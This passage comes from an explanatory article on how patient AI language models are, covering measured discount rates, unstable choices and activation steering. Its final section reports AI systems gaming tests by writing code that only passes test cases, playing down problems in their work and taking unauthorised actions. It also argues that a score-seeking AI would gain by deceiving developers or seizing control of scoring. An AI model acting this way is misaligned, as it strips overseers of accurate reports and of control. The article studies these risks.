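where a larger k means less patience. People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, and the models' values were three to eight times lower. On these figures, $100 in a year's time is worth about $17 today to the people and between $39 and $63 to the models. The models are patient by human standards, but a system with a discount factor of 0.99 a year would value the same payment at $99.

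The results were also unstable. Reasoning step by step made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient. In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. The deadline was one to five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options.

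Only leading commercial models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by following a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. Newer models have superseded o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, but the gap between those three and the small models suggests that greater capability helps a model plan for a deadline, which is different from making it care about the future.

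*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models it tested, including several designed to reason, didn't fit the usual theory of discounting. They didn't consistently become more willing to wait when the reward for waiting was larger or the delay was shorter. Many calculations about a superintelligence depend on a single discount factor, which would describe these models poorly.

Such questions may also not measure the model's own patience. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports one model's explanation that it had no use for money and no time preference of its own, but had recognised a psychology experiment and estimated how a typical person would answer. Models' explanations of their reasoning aren't always accurate, but this one shows how a model could give consistent answers without having the preferences they suggest.

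Developers might be able to adjust a system's patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it was answering and raised the odds that it would prefer a long-term option by a factor of about 3.4. They could also lower those odds. Stronger changes made its writing worse. If something similar worked on far more capable systems, their patience might depend more on their developers' choices than on their intelligence or lifespan.

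### Narrow goals in practice

Current AI systems show that an AI can cause trouble without vast ambitions. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, these systems routinely try to score well by doing things their developers didn't intend, such as writing code that works only on the test cases or playing down problems in their work. In 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions to achieve narrow task goals, and developers then paused some training.

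Developers could give an AI a high score using few resources, but they want to do so only for good work. An AI that wanted the score itself would therefore gain by deceiving them or taking control of the scoring, and it would have no reason to avoid harming people who got in the way.
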